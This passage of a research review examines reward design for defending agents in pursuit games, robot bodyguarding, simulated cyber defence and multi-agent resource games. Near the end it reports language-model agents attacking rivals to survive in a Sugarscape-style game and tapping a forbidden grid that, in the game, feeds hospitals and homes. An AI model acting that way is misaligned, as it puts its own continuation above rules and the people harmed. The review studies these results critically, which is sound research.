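where $u$ is the direction from the target to the attacker, $n$ is the number of defenders, and $D$ is the sum of $n$ arrows of length 1, one from each defender towards the attacker. If three defenders stand together between the target and the attacker, all the arrows agree with $u$ and each defender gets 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. If they fan out so that the outer arrows point 60 degrees to either side, $D$ shrinks from length 3 to length 2 and the term rises to about −0.17. Almost surrounding the attacker can bring it close to 0.5.

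Defenders receive these small amounts at every step. Over a full 60-second episode of 300 steps, each defender could collect about 48 points after discounting if the team kept the attacker almost surrounded, nearly as much as the 50 points for helping with a capture. Keeping the attacker out until time runs out also counts as a success in the tests, although it earns no direct reward.

Tao and colleagues compared ARBoids with the Boids rules alone and with ordinary reinforcement learning without Boids. ARBoids succeeded in over 90% of trials against attackers with up to twice the defenders' speed and turning rate. Across all the attackers tested, its average success rate was 10.4% higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning and 23.6% higher than that of Boids. All the learned defenders had trained in teams of three. As the team grew, ordinary reinforcement learning did worse, while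 ARBoids kept a fairly high success rate. In the tests that varied the attacker's agility, removing the formation term lowered ARBoids' success rate only slightly.

Wang and colleagues compared their method, EMFAC, with a hand-written rule and seven other learning methods. In games of 20 against 20, EMFAC stopped 65.8% of attackers, against 42.1% for MTMFAC, an earlier method for large teams. All the learning methods had the same reward, so this gap reflects how well they learned rather than a difference in what was rewarded. EMFAC's success rate fell to 42.9% without the component that selects which other defenders to take into account. In two-against-two tests with real drones, its success rate was 98.8%, compared with 98.7% for a method in which each drone learned independently. EMFAC's advantage therefore seems to matter mainly in large teams.

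The attackers in both studies followed fixed rules. ARBoids faced an attacker that was drawn to the target and steered away from nearby defenders, while the perimeter attackers flew at top speed towards the best breach point. The success rates therefore don't measure how well the defenders would do against an attacker trained to find their weaknesses.

### Protecting someone in a crowd

Reach-avoid games usually contain only attackers and defenders, so a defender can go anywhere without harming anyone else. In *Designing a Multi-Objective Reward Function for Creating Teams of Robotic Bodyguards*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2018) instead trained two to four simulated robots to protect a VIP among ten bystanders while interfering with the crowd as little as possible.

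Their simplest reward was

$$-1 + \prod_{i} (1 - \theta_i),$$

where $\theta_i$ is the threat from bystander $i$. The threat is 1 when the bystander is at the VIP's position and falls off exponentially with distance. Two bystanders with a threat of 0.5 each would cost every guard 0.75 per step. Since only distance matters, a harmless passer-by costs as much as an assailant in the same place. The guards left the VIP's side and lowered the threat by what the authors call "attacking" the crowd.

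Sheikh and Bölöni then added a penalty of 1 for every step a guard spent too close to the VIP or too far away. The threat term can never lower the reward by more than 1 per step, so a guard can no longer gain in any step by leaving its post. With this penalty, the guards stayed near the VIP. In a comparison of four rewards, the threat was lowest under the one that also included a small penalty for each message the guards sent.

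The added penalty protects the crowd only indirectly. None of the study's rewards penalize a guard for blocking or pushing a bystander, so a guard at the right distance could still obstruct people without losing reward. The comparison also measures only the threat to the VIP.

### When the defender's information is late or incomplete

A barrier guarantees that a defender starting from the right position wins against every attacker the model allows, including one that knows the defender's strategy. The guarantee holds only if the model is correct about speeds, dynamics and available information. Learned defenders have no such guarantee, but they can train in conditions for which nobody has solved the equation, such as wind acting on 50 different vehicles.

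Wang and colleagues' results suggest that relying on an inaccurate model can make defenders less effective. EMFAC earned more reward at every team size than their hand-written rule, which sent defenders straight to breach points computed without accounting for wind. The rule also avoided collisions crudely, which may account for part of the difference.

Zhao and colleagues extended the guarantee to a defender that sees the attacker's position only after a fixed delay $\tau$. The attack region then becomes

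$$\lVert x_D - p \rVert - \frac{v_D}{v_A} \lVert x_A - p \rVert + v_D \tau - \rho \ge 0.$$

The delay has the same effect as reducing the capture radius by $v_D \tau$, the distance the defender could have covered in that time. The result requires the defender to be faster than the attacker and to have a capture radius larger than the distance the attacker covers during the delay. Otherwise, the defender could follow the attacker's old positions forever. Both sides must also know the length of the delay.

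In the simulated example, the delay exactly cancelled the capture radius. When both sides played optimally, the attacker got within 1.337 units of the target before capture. Without the delay, the formula gives a closest approach of about 1.45. When the defender instead chased the attacker's last observed position, the attacker got within 1.257. When the attacker instead ran straight at the target, it got no closer than 1.390. A defender that knows the delay can calculate the delay's effect in advance and still play optimally.

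Defending is harder when the attackers' speeds are unknown. In *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (Wu, Tan and colleagues, 2026), one defender faces two attackers and knows only a minimum for each one's top speed. The defender has to decide which attacker to catch first, and the best order can depend on their true speeds.

The attackers can exploit this by moving at the known minimum speeds. Their movements then reveal nothing about their top speeds, so even a defender rewarded for gathering information would learn little by watching. From some starting positions, every move the defender can make is a mistake for at least one possible pair of top speeds. If it guesses wrong, the attackers speed up and it catches one fewer than it could have. A correct guess gains it nothing extra. The attackers risk nothing by starting slowly, because they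 switch to full speed before it can hurt their chances.

Wu and colleagues fixed the positions of the defender and one attacker and varied the position of the other attacker. The defender faced this dilemma over a substantial part of the area they tested. In one of their two cases, the defender still had to guess even though the attackers had no speed in reserve, because their true top speeds equalled the known minimums.

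## Defending a computer network

Real computer networks are too complicated for researchers to compute a barrier like those in reach-avoid games, and an intruder often has access to part of the network before the defender can respond. Researchers therefore train defenders in simulators, with a reward that has to reflect what they want protected and what they are willing to give up to protect it.

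### What a defending agent sees and does

*Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, describes the usual set-up. A defending program, the blue agent, protects a group of machines against an attacking program, the red agent, which follows a fixed strategy. Some simulators add green agents that imitate ordinary users. The defender never sees the full state of the network. At each step it might receive one bit per machine, showing whether an intrusion has been detected there. It then picks an action from a list, such as scanning the network or restoring a machine to a clean state.

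The usual reward is dense and combines many penalties. In a typical example from Hicks and colleagues, the defender loses 2 points when the attacker compromises a machine, loses 1 point for restoring a machine, and gains 0.1 points for doing nothing.

Most of the evidence here comes from three simulators. Yawning Titan reduces a network to a graph of connected machines. CAGE 2 has 13 machines in three sections, or subnets: users' computers, enterprise servers and operational machines. The attacker starts among the users' computers and tries to reach an operational server and disrupt it, which is called an impact. The defender observes 52 bits and chooses among 145 actions. CAGE 4 has a team of five defending agents, whose actions can take several steps to complete.

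Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, write the CAGE 2 reward as

$$r_t = -0.1\,(h_t - 1) - v_t - b_t - 10\,m_t.$$

Here $h_t$ and $v_t$ are the numbers of compromised hosts and servers, $b_t$ is 1 if the defender restores a machine, and $m_t$ is 1 if the attacker achieves an impact. Restoring a user's computer incurs the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten steps. A defender that considered only these two penalties would not restore the computer unless it expected the intrusion to last more than ten steps. But the attacker needs the users' computers to reach everything else, so an intrusion with a small penalty can lead to one with a much larger penalty.

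### Five rewards for the same task

*Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence* (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026) tested whether simpler, sparse rewards work better. In its version of Yawning Titan, the attacker enters a chain of 2 to 50 machines at a fixed point. It attacks in 90% of steps, and its attacks never fail. The defender can scan, restore a machine or place a decoy. For each combination of reward, network size and turn order, the researchers trained 25 agents with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

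To compare agents with different rewards on a common score, Bates and colleagues counted compromised machines both during and at the end of each step and used the larger number. Counting only at the end would miss machines that the attacker took and the defender restored within the same step. The table gives the average per step, so lower is better.

| Reward at each step | All sizes and turn orders | 50 machines, attacker first | 50 machines, defender first | 50 machines, random order |
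|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 if none compromised, −1 if all compromised | 2.00 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 18.04 |
| +1 if none compromised | 2.69 | 0.90 | 1.36 | 26.98 |
| −1 per compromised machine, plus charges for actions | 6.21 | 10.05 | 6.71 | 31.44 |
| −1 per compromised machine | 6.29 | 12.53 | 8.42 | 32.39 |
| −1 if all compromised | 10.29 | 22.84 | 24.33 | 33.10 |

The results for the two dense rewards are too close to rank, especially as the paper's breakdown for the one that penalizes actions mistakenly lists an average of 8.73 compromised machines in a network of five. Both rewards given for a clean network led to much better results. When the attacker moves first, no defender can average fewer than 0.90 compromised machines, because 90% of steps begin with a successful attack. In the largest network, all 50 agents trained with these two rewards reached that limit, and none of the 75 agents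 trained with the other rewards did.

The agents trained on dense rewards did worse than the sparse agents, even though the sparse agents' policy would have earned more under the dense rewards too. The sparse agents that reached 0.90 restored a machine at every step, so every step ended with a clean network. That policy would earn 0 per episode, the maximum, under the plain dense reward, and −50 under the version that subtracts 0.5 for each restoration. The agents trained on these two rewards averaged about −493 and −658 across network sizes.

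One possible cause is that the standard implementation of PPO puts a shared limit on the size of updates to two networks, one that predicts future reward and one that chooses actions. Bates and colleagues found that adding a constant to the sparse reward, which cannot change the best policy here, could make the prediction errors so large that they used up this limit. Dense rewards produce much larger totals and may cause the same problem. The researchers fixed it for shifted versions of the sparse reward but did not test the fix on dense rewards. They did rule out the sign of the reward as the cause, since an agent rewarded for each clean machine did about as well as one penalized for each compromised machine.

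A reward that only penalizes total compromise becomes less informative as the agent improves. Once the agent can reliably keep one machine clean, it stops losing reward and has no reason to protect the others. When the attacker moved first, these agents earned an average of 0.0, the best possible return, while the attacker held 9.3 machines on average. The same penalty seems to help in large networks when it is combined with a bonus for a clean network. With 20 or 50 machines, agents trained with both terms did better than agents trained with the bonus alone, although they did worse in the smaller networks. The penalty may give an agent that is losing badly something to learn from before it can keep the network clean.

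Every reward gave worse results when the turn order was random. The starting order was random and then alternated from step to step, so the attacker sometimes moved twice before the defender could respond. Even with the best reward, the attacker held an average of 18 machines out of 50. The best single agent with that reward kept the average to 0.94, so a good policy existed but training did not find it reliably. The algorithm was partly responsible, because when DQN, another standard method, was used with the same reward, an average of 1.23 machines were compromised in random order across all network sizes, compared with 4.50 for PPO.

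### Average results and bad episodes

Bates and colleagues also conclude that sparse rewards produce lower-risk defenders. They measure risk as the average score in the worst 5% of test episodes, a form of CVaR. In Yawning Titan, this average was 2.16 and 2.87 for the two sparse rewards given for a clean network, and about 6.5 for the dense rewards. But each figure is only slightly above the same reward's average over all test episodes, so the risk figures add little to the comparison.

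MiniCAGE, a faster version of CAGE 2 with fewer bugs, is a better test because its bad episodes are much worse than its typical ones. The defender receives the sparse reward only if no machines are compromised and the attacker is still in the users' subnet, and it receives the sparse penalty when the attacker impacts the operational server.

| Reward | Average compromised machines | Average in the worst 5% | Impacts per episode |
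|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse payment | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 |
| Sparse payment and charge | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 |
| CAGE 2's dense reward | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 |
| Sparse charge | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 |

The claim that sparse rewards lower risk does not hold here. Agents trained with the sparse reward scored slightly better on average than those trained with the dense reward, but their worst episodes were considerably worse and they allowed about nine times as many impacts. The pattern was the same with DQN. When the researchers rescored the agents with CAGE 2's own reward, the sparse-reward agents had the better median per step (−0.97 against −1.09) but the worse mean (−1.37 against −0.99).

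The two rewards led to different defences. Agents with the sparse reward restored users' computers 63 times per episode and enterprise servers 3 times, which mostly confined the attacker to the users' subnet. Agents with the dense reward restored users' computers 16 times and enterprise servers 57 times, as one would expect when an intrusion on a user's computer is penalised a tenth as much as one on an enterprise server. They often let the attacker gain high-level access to the enterprise servers but almost always stopped it before an impact.

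Bates and colleagues suggest that further tuning might fix the sparse agents' bad episodes. Alternatively, they write, the surest way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice enterprise servers and keep the attacker stuck there, a strategy they consider untenable in practice. Their score counts every machine equally, so it cannot resolve this. An operator who cares mostly about the operational server would have good reason to choose the dense reward.

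The researchers do not claim that sparse rewards are always better. Their episodes start with a clean or nearly clean network, so an agent receives the sparse reward from the beginning and only has to learn to keep receiving it. An agent that started with a badly compromised network might have to clean many machines before it received any reward. The attackers also followed fixed strategies and did not look for weaknesses in the trained defenders.

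### What a CAGE 4 score includes

A dense reward can also make a defender's score hard to interpret. *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (Rice, Park and Kwasinski, November 2026) audits CAGE 4 and its two reference defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert. According to the published reward tables, defenders lose points when users cannot work or reach services and when the attacker achieves an impact. The audit found that the simulator also deducts one point for every Restore action, which the tables omit.

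Against the standard attacker, KEEP scored −187.32 per episode and used 77.46 Restore actions. The unlisted penalty for Restore actions made up 41.4% of its loss. H-MARL Expert scored −136.43, and the penalty made up 27.3% of its loss. The penalty accounts for about 40 of the 51 points between the two defenders, so most of H-MARL Expert's lead came from restoring machines less often. A reader who knew only the published reward might conclude that H-MARL Expert protected users much better.

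The scores also depend heavily on the attacker. Rice and colleagues built one that takes full control of machines sooner, returns more often to machines it already controls and spends more time causing damage. Against this attacker, KEEP's score fell from about −187 to −1116 and H-MARL's from −136 to −843. The penalty for using Restore made up only 6.6% of KEEP's losses and 4.9% of H-MARL's. H-MARL still scored higher, but a score against the standard attacker gives little indication of the losses a more destructive one could cause.

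In CAGE 4, the simulator discards any order an agent receives while it is busy, and restoring a machine keeps an agent busy for five steps. The simulator reports no error, but still deducts a point if the discarded order was a Restore. Rice and colleagues tested this with a scripted supervisor that could see the true state of the network and order agents to restore compromised machines. Against the damage-focused attacker, when the supervisor sent orders immediately, only 60.5% of those to KEEP's agents and 35.8% of those to H-MARL's took effect. When it waited until the agent was free, about 99% took effect.

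| Gain from waiting until the agent is free (points per episode) | KEEP | H-MARL Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Standard attacker | 25.3 | 27.6 |
| Damage-focused attacker | 172.7 | 316.3 |

Much of the gain against the standard attacker came from avoiding penalties for discarded orders. Against the damage-focused attacker, avoiding these penalties explains only 12 points of the gain for KEEP and 21 for H-MARL, and the rest came from other parts of the reward. The supervisor also waited at least 32 steps before sending the same agent another order, even if the simulator had discarded the last one. A supervisor that retried sooner would have lost less by sending orders immediately.

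Researchers could draw the wrong conclusion about supervision if the supervisor's orders are poorly timed. Against the standard attacker, H-MARL did 24.3 points worse with immediate orders than with no supervisor, while delayed orders made no clear difference. Immediate orders recovered 14.0% of the extra loss that the damage-focused attacker caused H-MARL and 48.7% of the extra loss it caused KEEP, which made H-MARL seem much harder to help. Delayed orders recovered 58.7% for H-MARL and 67.3% for KEEP.

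Small differences between CAGE 4 scores may also be due to chance. KEEP chooses its actions at random according to learned probabilities, and this randomness accounts for 88.9% of the variation in its results between episodes. An average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 6.3 points, which is larger than the 4.65 points between the top two entries on the competition's leaderboard.

### Rewards written by a language model

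Choosing the numbers in a dense reward takes time and expertise, so some researchers have used language models to do it. Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, used Claude Sonnet 4 to write rewards for a simulated network of 15 machines. The defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing. The researchers gave the model a description of the simulator and its standard reward, then asked for a more "proactive" defender.

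The standard reward subtracts 20 for placing a decoy and nothing for waiting. Claude's first version adds 20 for placing a decoy and subtracts 5 for waiting. The researchers then asked for a version that still penalized decoys, and the second version subtracts 5 for either action, with a smaller recurring penalty for the decoy than for waiting.

Claude also wrote "stealthy" and "aggressive" versions of the attacker's reward, whose values determine how much the defender loses or gains when the attacker acts. An impact has an immediate value of 50 in the standard version, 150 in the aggressive version and 15 in the stealthy version. The aggressive and stealthy versions also add a recurring value of 50. The attacker is a fixed script that does not learn from rewards, so the different versions changed the defender's incentives but not the attacker's behavior.

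Mukherjee and colleagues trained a defender for each of the nine combinations and measured how long it delayed the attacker's first impact. The table gives the number of steps the attacker needed in at least 95% of episodes.

| Defender's reward | Standard attacker values | "Stealthy" values | "Aggressive" values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| First proactive version | 11 | 13 | 12 |
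| Second proactive version | 11 | 18 | 15 |

The researchers recommend using the standard defender against a standard attacker and the second proactive defender against a stealthy or aggressive one. Their experiment does not support this advice, because all nine defenders faced the same attacker. The table compares nine rewards for one task, and the best result, 18 steps, came from the second proactive version with the stealthy values. That ranking is uncertain because each result comes from 50 episodes, so the 95% figure depends on the two or three in which the attacker was fastest.

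Rewarding decoys directly did not produce the longest delays. With the stealthy values, the two proactive defenders placed decoys about equally often, in 35.1% and 34.2% of their actions before the first impact, but the delays were 13 and 18 steps. The first defender is rewarded for a decoy whether or not it slows the attacker, so it can earn a high reward without delaying an impact for long.

### Security, service and operators' priorities

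A defender can protect a network but make it difficult to use. In Yawning Titan, the best agents restored a machine at every step when the attacker moved first, and neither of their rewards penalized the disruption. In MiniCAGE, agents with the sparse reward restored machines less often than agents with the dense reward, but still did so in about two-thirds of steps.

*Training RL Agents for Multi-Objective Network Defense Tasks* (Molina-Markham, Robaina and colleagues, 2025) combines security and service quality in one sparse reward, given at the end of an episode. Before rescaling, the agent gets 1 for winning or −1 for losing, plus a service score between −1 and 1. It loses points for unnecessarily isolating or relocating machines. To win against most attacks, it has to lure the attacker to a fake target, so it cannot win just by disconnecting compromised machines. If there is no attack,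 the agent does best by leaving the service undisturbed.

With these weights, and ignoring the penalties for actions, an agent that wins but ruins the service gets 1 − 1 = 0, the same as one that loses but keeps the service perfect. An operator who would never accept a ruined service in exchange for a win needs different weights.

The researchers trained one agent on a fixed task and another on varied tasks that became harder as it improved, then tested both on a network of 200 machines. The agent trained on varied tasks was better at stopping attacks, including a denial-of-service attack it had never encountered, but the agent trained on the fixed task maintained better service when there was no attack.

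Mujtaba and colleagues studied priorities that an operator might want to change after training. They modified CAGE 2 to include authentication, database and front-end servers that matter for confidentiality, integrity or availability. They left these servers out of the ordinary reward, so training on that reward gave an agent no incentive to protect them.

One way to add a priority is to pay a bonus during training for actions that serve it. The researchers compared this with changing the action probabilities of an agent that had already finished training:

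$$\pi(a \mid o) = (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{RL}}(a \mid o) + \alpha\,\pi_{\text{align}}(a \mid o).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{RL}}$ is the trained policy, and $\pi_{\text{align}}$ favours actions that protect the servers relevant to the chosen priority. The operator can adjust $\alpha$ at any time, whereas a new bonus requires retraining. The table gives results against an attacker that targets these servers. "Damage" is a weighted measure of harm to all three properties, and the CAGE reward covers the rest of the network.

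| Method | Confidentiality, 16 machines: damage | CAGE reward | Availability, 46 machines: damage | CAGE reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | 0.61 | −588 | 0.59 | −2,102 |
| Large training bonus | 0.27 | −723 | 0.48 | −2,974 |
| Mixed policy, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.29 | −991 | 0.14 | −11,627 |
| Priority policy only, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.27 | −3,648 | 0.08 | −29,726 |

On the small network, the bonus reduced damage as much as full use of the priority policy, with far smaller losses elsewhere. On the larger network, the bonus barely improved availability, and the agents chose actions that served this priority in only 6% of steps. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest that the bonus becomes too rare or too weak a signal as the number of possible states and actions grows. Changing the policy after training still worked, but even at $\alpha = 0.5$ the loss in the rest of the network was more than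 five times as large as with no priority.

Whether the training bonus collapses on larger networks, as the researchers describe, depends on the priority. For confidentiality on 46 machines, agents with the bonus chose actions that served the priority in 55% of steps, down from 90% on the small network. However, their damage was 0.32, almost the same as the mixed policy's 0.31, and their CAGE reward was better. The share of steps devoted to a priority is therefore a poor substitute for measuring damage, especially when comparing the bonus with a method that raises this share directly.

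## Aggression that no one rewarded, and rewards that depend on others' returns

The attackers in the network simulators were scripted to be hostile. Agents can also learn to attack each other when their rewards contain no term for harm, if attacking leaves them with more of whatever earns reward.

### Fighting over apples

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents in a game called Gathering. An agent gets 1 point for each apple it collects, and the apple grows back after a fixed number of frames. Agents can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while, but neither agent gains or loses points for this.

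The researchers varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a removed agent stayed out. After 40 million training steps, they measured how often agents fired while both agents were in the game. Agents fired more when apples were scarcer and removals were longer. These differences appeared early in training, and when an agent's firing rate changed later, it almost always rose.

Leibo and colleagues classified the incentives by treating the choice between a peaceful and an aggressive policy as a single move. They took peaceful policies from settings with plentiful apples and short removals, and aggressive ones from settings with scarce apples and long removals, then played them against each other in every combination. Many settings were social dilemmas, in which two peaceful agents do better than two aggressive ones but each has a reason to attack. Most of these were prisoner's dilemmas,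 where attacking is better whatever the rival does. An attacker gets all the apples if its rival is peaceful. If both are aggressive, they take turns removing each other, so each has some time alone with the apples, which a peaceful agent facing an attacker never gets.

The first of these motives, greed, follows from a simple calculation. Let $p$ be the probability that an attack removes the rival, $N$ the number of frames the rival stays out, $\Delta$ the extra apples per frame the attacker collects in that time, and $m$ the apples it misses while aiming and firing. Attacking pays when

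$$p \,\Delta\, N > m.$$

Suppose that 0.2 apples grow per frame, the two agents share them equally, and an attack takes six frames, so the attacker forgoes $m = 0.6$ apples. Let $p = 0.5$ and $N = 25$. An agent fast enough to collect every apple gains 0.1 apples per frame while its rival is absent. The attack then brings in 1.25 apples on average, which is more than 0.6, so it is worth making. An agent that can collect only 0.12 apples per frame when alone gains just 0.02 per frame, or 0.25 on average per attack, and should keep picking apples.

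Whether apples are plentiful or scarce therefore depends on how many one agent can collect. Leibo and colleagues found that when apples grew back very quickly, even patient agents did not learn to attack, because a single agent could not keep up with the supply. Extreme scarcity does not remove the incentive to attack in the same way. If the fast agent's apples grow half as quickly, both the gain from an attack and the number of apples the agent misses by attacking are halved.

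Patience matters because the loss from an attack comes before the gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the fast agent values its extra apples at 1.10, still more than the 0.6 it gives up. At 0.9, it values them at only 0.42, so it should not attack. In the experiments, agents that discounted the future less did attack more readily.

Agents with larger neural networks also attacked more, probably because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than collecting apples. If so, an agent may be peaceful only because it hasn't learned to aim.

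### When aggression protects a shared resource

Another experiment from the same year showed that aggression can also benefit a group. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, trained twelve agents in an orchard where apples grow back faster when more uneaten apples are nearby. If agents strip an area bare, nothing grows there for the rest of the episode. Agents can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, again with no direct reward or penalty.

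During roughly the first 900 episodes, the agents learned to find apples and stopped using the beam. They then became so good at harvesting that they emptied the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as they had when moving at random. From about episode 1,500, the harvest recovered as agents learned to shoot each other, first when apples were very scarce and later when they were more plentiful. The harvest eventually rose slightly above its starting level because agents that were out of the game could not pick apples. When the researchers disabled the beam, agents often emptied the orchard before the episode ended.

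In a separate experiment, only one of the twelve agents had a beam. It took over a small territory, kept the others out and harvested it sustainably, while the others exhausted most of the remaining orchard. An agent that shares an area has little reason to leave apples for later, since another will probably take them. Excluding the others makes restraint worthwhile, a benefit that the calculation for Gathering leaves out.

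The benefits were unevenly distributed. When all agents had beams, and walls divided the orchard into regions with one entrance each, the first agent to learn to hold a region could take most of the apples for a long time. Harvests were more equal when regions had several entrances or the orchard had no walls.

Perolat and colleagues also compared groups with different numbers of shooters. Late in training, an agent always did better with a policy that used the beam, so the Nash equilibrium was for everyone to shoot. But the total harvest was highest when seven agents did not shoot. Some shooting helped the group, but agents had an incentive to shoot more than was best for the total harvest.

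Agents can also become aggressive because of the agents they trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) presents a collection of multi-agent games. One of its tests uses agents that were rewarded for claiming territory and trained alongside others given an extra reward for destructive shooting. Those without the extra reward became fairly aggressive too. A group that meets them must still be able to defend itself, even if its own members have learned to divide the territory peacefully.

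### One agent goes first and the other gives way

Two agents with the same reward can end up with different levels of aggression. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained For Avoidance Behave Like Hawks And Doves*, trained two agents to cross a grid along conflicting paths. Each received a reward for reaching the far side, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every frame the crossing took. Their starting positions were symmetric, but one agent learned to go straight while the other learned to step aside or wait. Whichever agent found the reward first learned to go straight.

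The payoffs resemble those of the hawk-dove game, also known as Chicken. An agent does best by going straight while the other gives way. Giving way is slightly worse, and a collision is much worse for both. If one agent always goes straight, the other's best response is to give way, so each choice of who goes first is an equilibrium. In Gathering, by contrast, an agent under attack usually does best by shooting back.

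Going straight is a mild form of aggression, since it delays the other agent only briefly. It is risky because it works only if the other agent gives way. Two agents that had each learned to go straight in separate training runs would collide if they met. Reddi and Vinnicombe do not say how many times they repeated the training, so it is unclear how reliably one agent takes the aggressive role.

### Language models under scarcity

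The agents in these games attacked because attacking had increased their reward during training. Researchers have also placed language models in survival games without training them on any reward from the game. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) tested eight models in a grid world based on Sugarscape, a simulation of agents that compete for food. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay put, and it dies when it runs out. Agents can share energy, reproduce, or kill a nearby agent and take its energy. The prompt included these rules but no goal.

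When food was plentiful, agents reproduced and shared energy without being told to. In larger simulations with up to 60 agents, GPT-4o shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash also attacked, while GPT-4.1 mini mostly tried to reproduce.

To test extreme scarcity, the researchers put two agents next to each other with 20 units of energy each and no food anywhere. They repeated the test with an added sentence telling the model it was a player in a simulation game.

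| Model | Trials with an attack | Trials with sharing | Trials with an attack, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 0% | 0% | 0% |

An agent that maximized only its own survival time would always attack here, because the victim's energy could keep the attacker alive for up to 20 more steps. Five of the eight models never attacked, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, although Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive.

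The percentages are also less precise than they look. All are multiples of one-sixth, which suggests six trials per condition. In that case, GPT-4o's attacks fell from five to one with the extra sentence, and a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if the sentence had no effect.

The models may have been imitating human writing, which contains many accounts of starving people who turn on each other. A prompt about dwindling energy and killing for food may lead a model to continue in the same way. GPT-4o attacked less under the "game" prompt, and Masumori and Ikegami think this suggests that its other attacks reflected a genuine survival instinct. But that prompt did not change the payoffs, so an agent that valued survival had just as much reason to attack. Imitation explains the lower attack rate at least as well.

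The researchers attribute the behaviour to patterns in human text and leave open whether it involves real goals. Replacing "attack and kill" with milder wording made little difference, so the word "kill" alone does not explain the attacks. A better test would keep the wording fixed and vary how much energy an attack yields.

Mohammadi and Yavari (2025), in *Survival at Any Cost?*, studied harm to people rather than rivals. Four copies of a model had to survive for 13 turns, and each used one unit of power per turn. They could draw on a shared battery or tap a forbidden grid that, according to the prompt, supplied hospitals and homes. Even in the scarcest setting, all four could survive by sharing the battery equally. In the most generous setting, they started with enough power to last the whole game.

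Qwen 2.5 72B tapped the grid an average of 19.7 times per game when power was plentiful and 31.3 times when it was scarce. Each tap supplied 10 units, and the four agents together needed only 52 for the whole game, so most of the taps were not needed for survival. Claude 3.5 Haiku almost never used the grid in either setting. Scarcity significantly changed the behaviour of five of the eleven models. The choice of model mattered more, as two models in the same setting differed significantly in about 84% of comparisons.

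The models in both studies date from 2025 or earlier, so the attack and rule-breaking rates say little about current ones.

### Weighting other agents' returns

A designer can encourage or discourage aggression directly by including other agents' returns in an agent's objective. One way is social value orientation, a concept from psychology and the source of the angle $\theta$ that earlier weighted two players' costs. With returns and several agents, the objective is

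$$U_i = \cos\theta \, G_i + \sin\theta \, \bar{G}_{-i},$$

where $G_i$ is the agent's own return and $\bar{G}_{-i}$ is the average return of the others. As before, an agent at 0° is selfish and one at −90° tries only to lower the others' returns, as do agents trained to defeat one particular opponent. The objective at −45°, own return minus the others' average, is called a relative reward. At 45° both terms have equal positive weight.

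*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses a single weight on others' welfare instead of an angle. A weight of −1 means an agent values harm to others as much as its own gain. The method assumes each agent has the same attitude towards everyone, so it would not capture an agent that is spiteful towards one rival and friendly to the rest.

With two agents, suppose an action costs the agent $c$ and the other agent $d$. The objective changes by

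$$-c\cos\theta - d\sin\theta.$$

If $\theta$ is negative, the second term is positive, and the agent will give up as much as $\tan|\theta|$ of its own return for each unit of harm. If $\theta$ is positive, the agent will take a gain $g$ that lowers the other agent's return by $d$ only when $g > d\tan\theta$.

In the Gathering example, the fast agent gains a net 0.65 apples by attacking, and its rival loses about 1.25. An agent with an angle above 27.5° would not make this attack. The slow agent loses 0.35 apples by attacking, but its rival again loses 1.25, so the slow agent should attack if its angle is below −15.6°. A sufficiently spiteful agent would therefore attack even when apples are so plentiful that a selfish agent has no reason to.

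Spite can also prevent one agent from giving way. In Leibo and colleagues' example of Chicken, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 0 if they clash, while an aggressor gets 4 and a player who yields gets 1. A selfish player yields to an aggressor because 1 is better than 0. With a relative reward, yielding scores 1 − 4 = −3 and clashing scores 0, so both players fight and get 0. Any angle below about −14° has this effect.

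Psychologists classify people as competitive at a similar point. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) describes the usual test, in which a person chooses six times how to divide resources with someone else. The result is an angle, which counts as competitive below −12.04° and cooperative between 22.45° and 57.15°. A person at −12.04° would give up about 0.21 units of their own payoff to reduce the other person's by 1 unit.

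### Penalising the wrong balance of rewards

Many learning experiments use a different version of social value orientation, from McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*. An agent's reward angle describes how the group's rewards are distributed, and the agent pays a penalty when this angle differs from its target:

$$U_i = r_i - w\,\big|\theta_{\text{target}} - \theta(R)\big|, \qquad \theta(R) = \arctan\!\left(\frac{\bar{r}_{-i}}{r_i}\right).$$

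Here $r_i$ is the agent's reward, $\bar{r}_{-i}$ is the other agents' average reward, and $w$ sets the size of the penalty. If all rewards are positive, the reward angle lies between 0° and 90°. An agent with a target of −45° can then get closer to it only by moving the angle towards 0°, which means reducing the others' average reward relative to its own.

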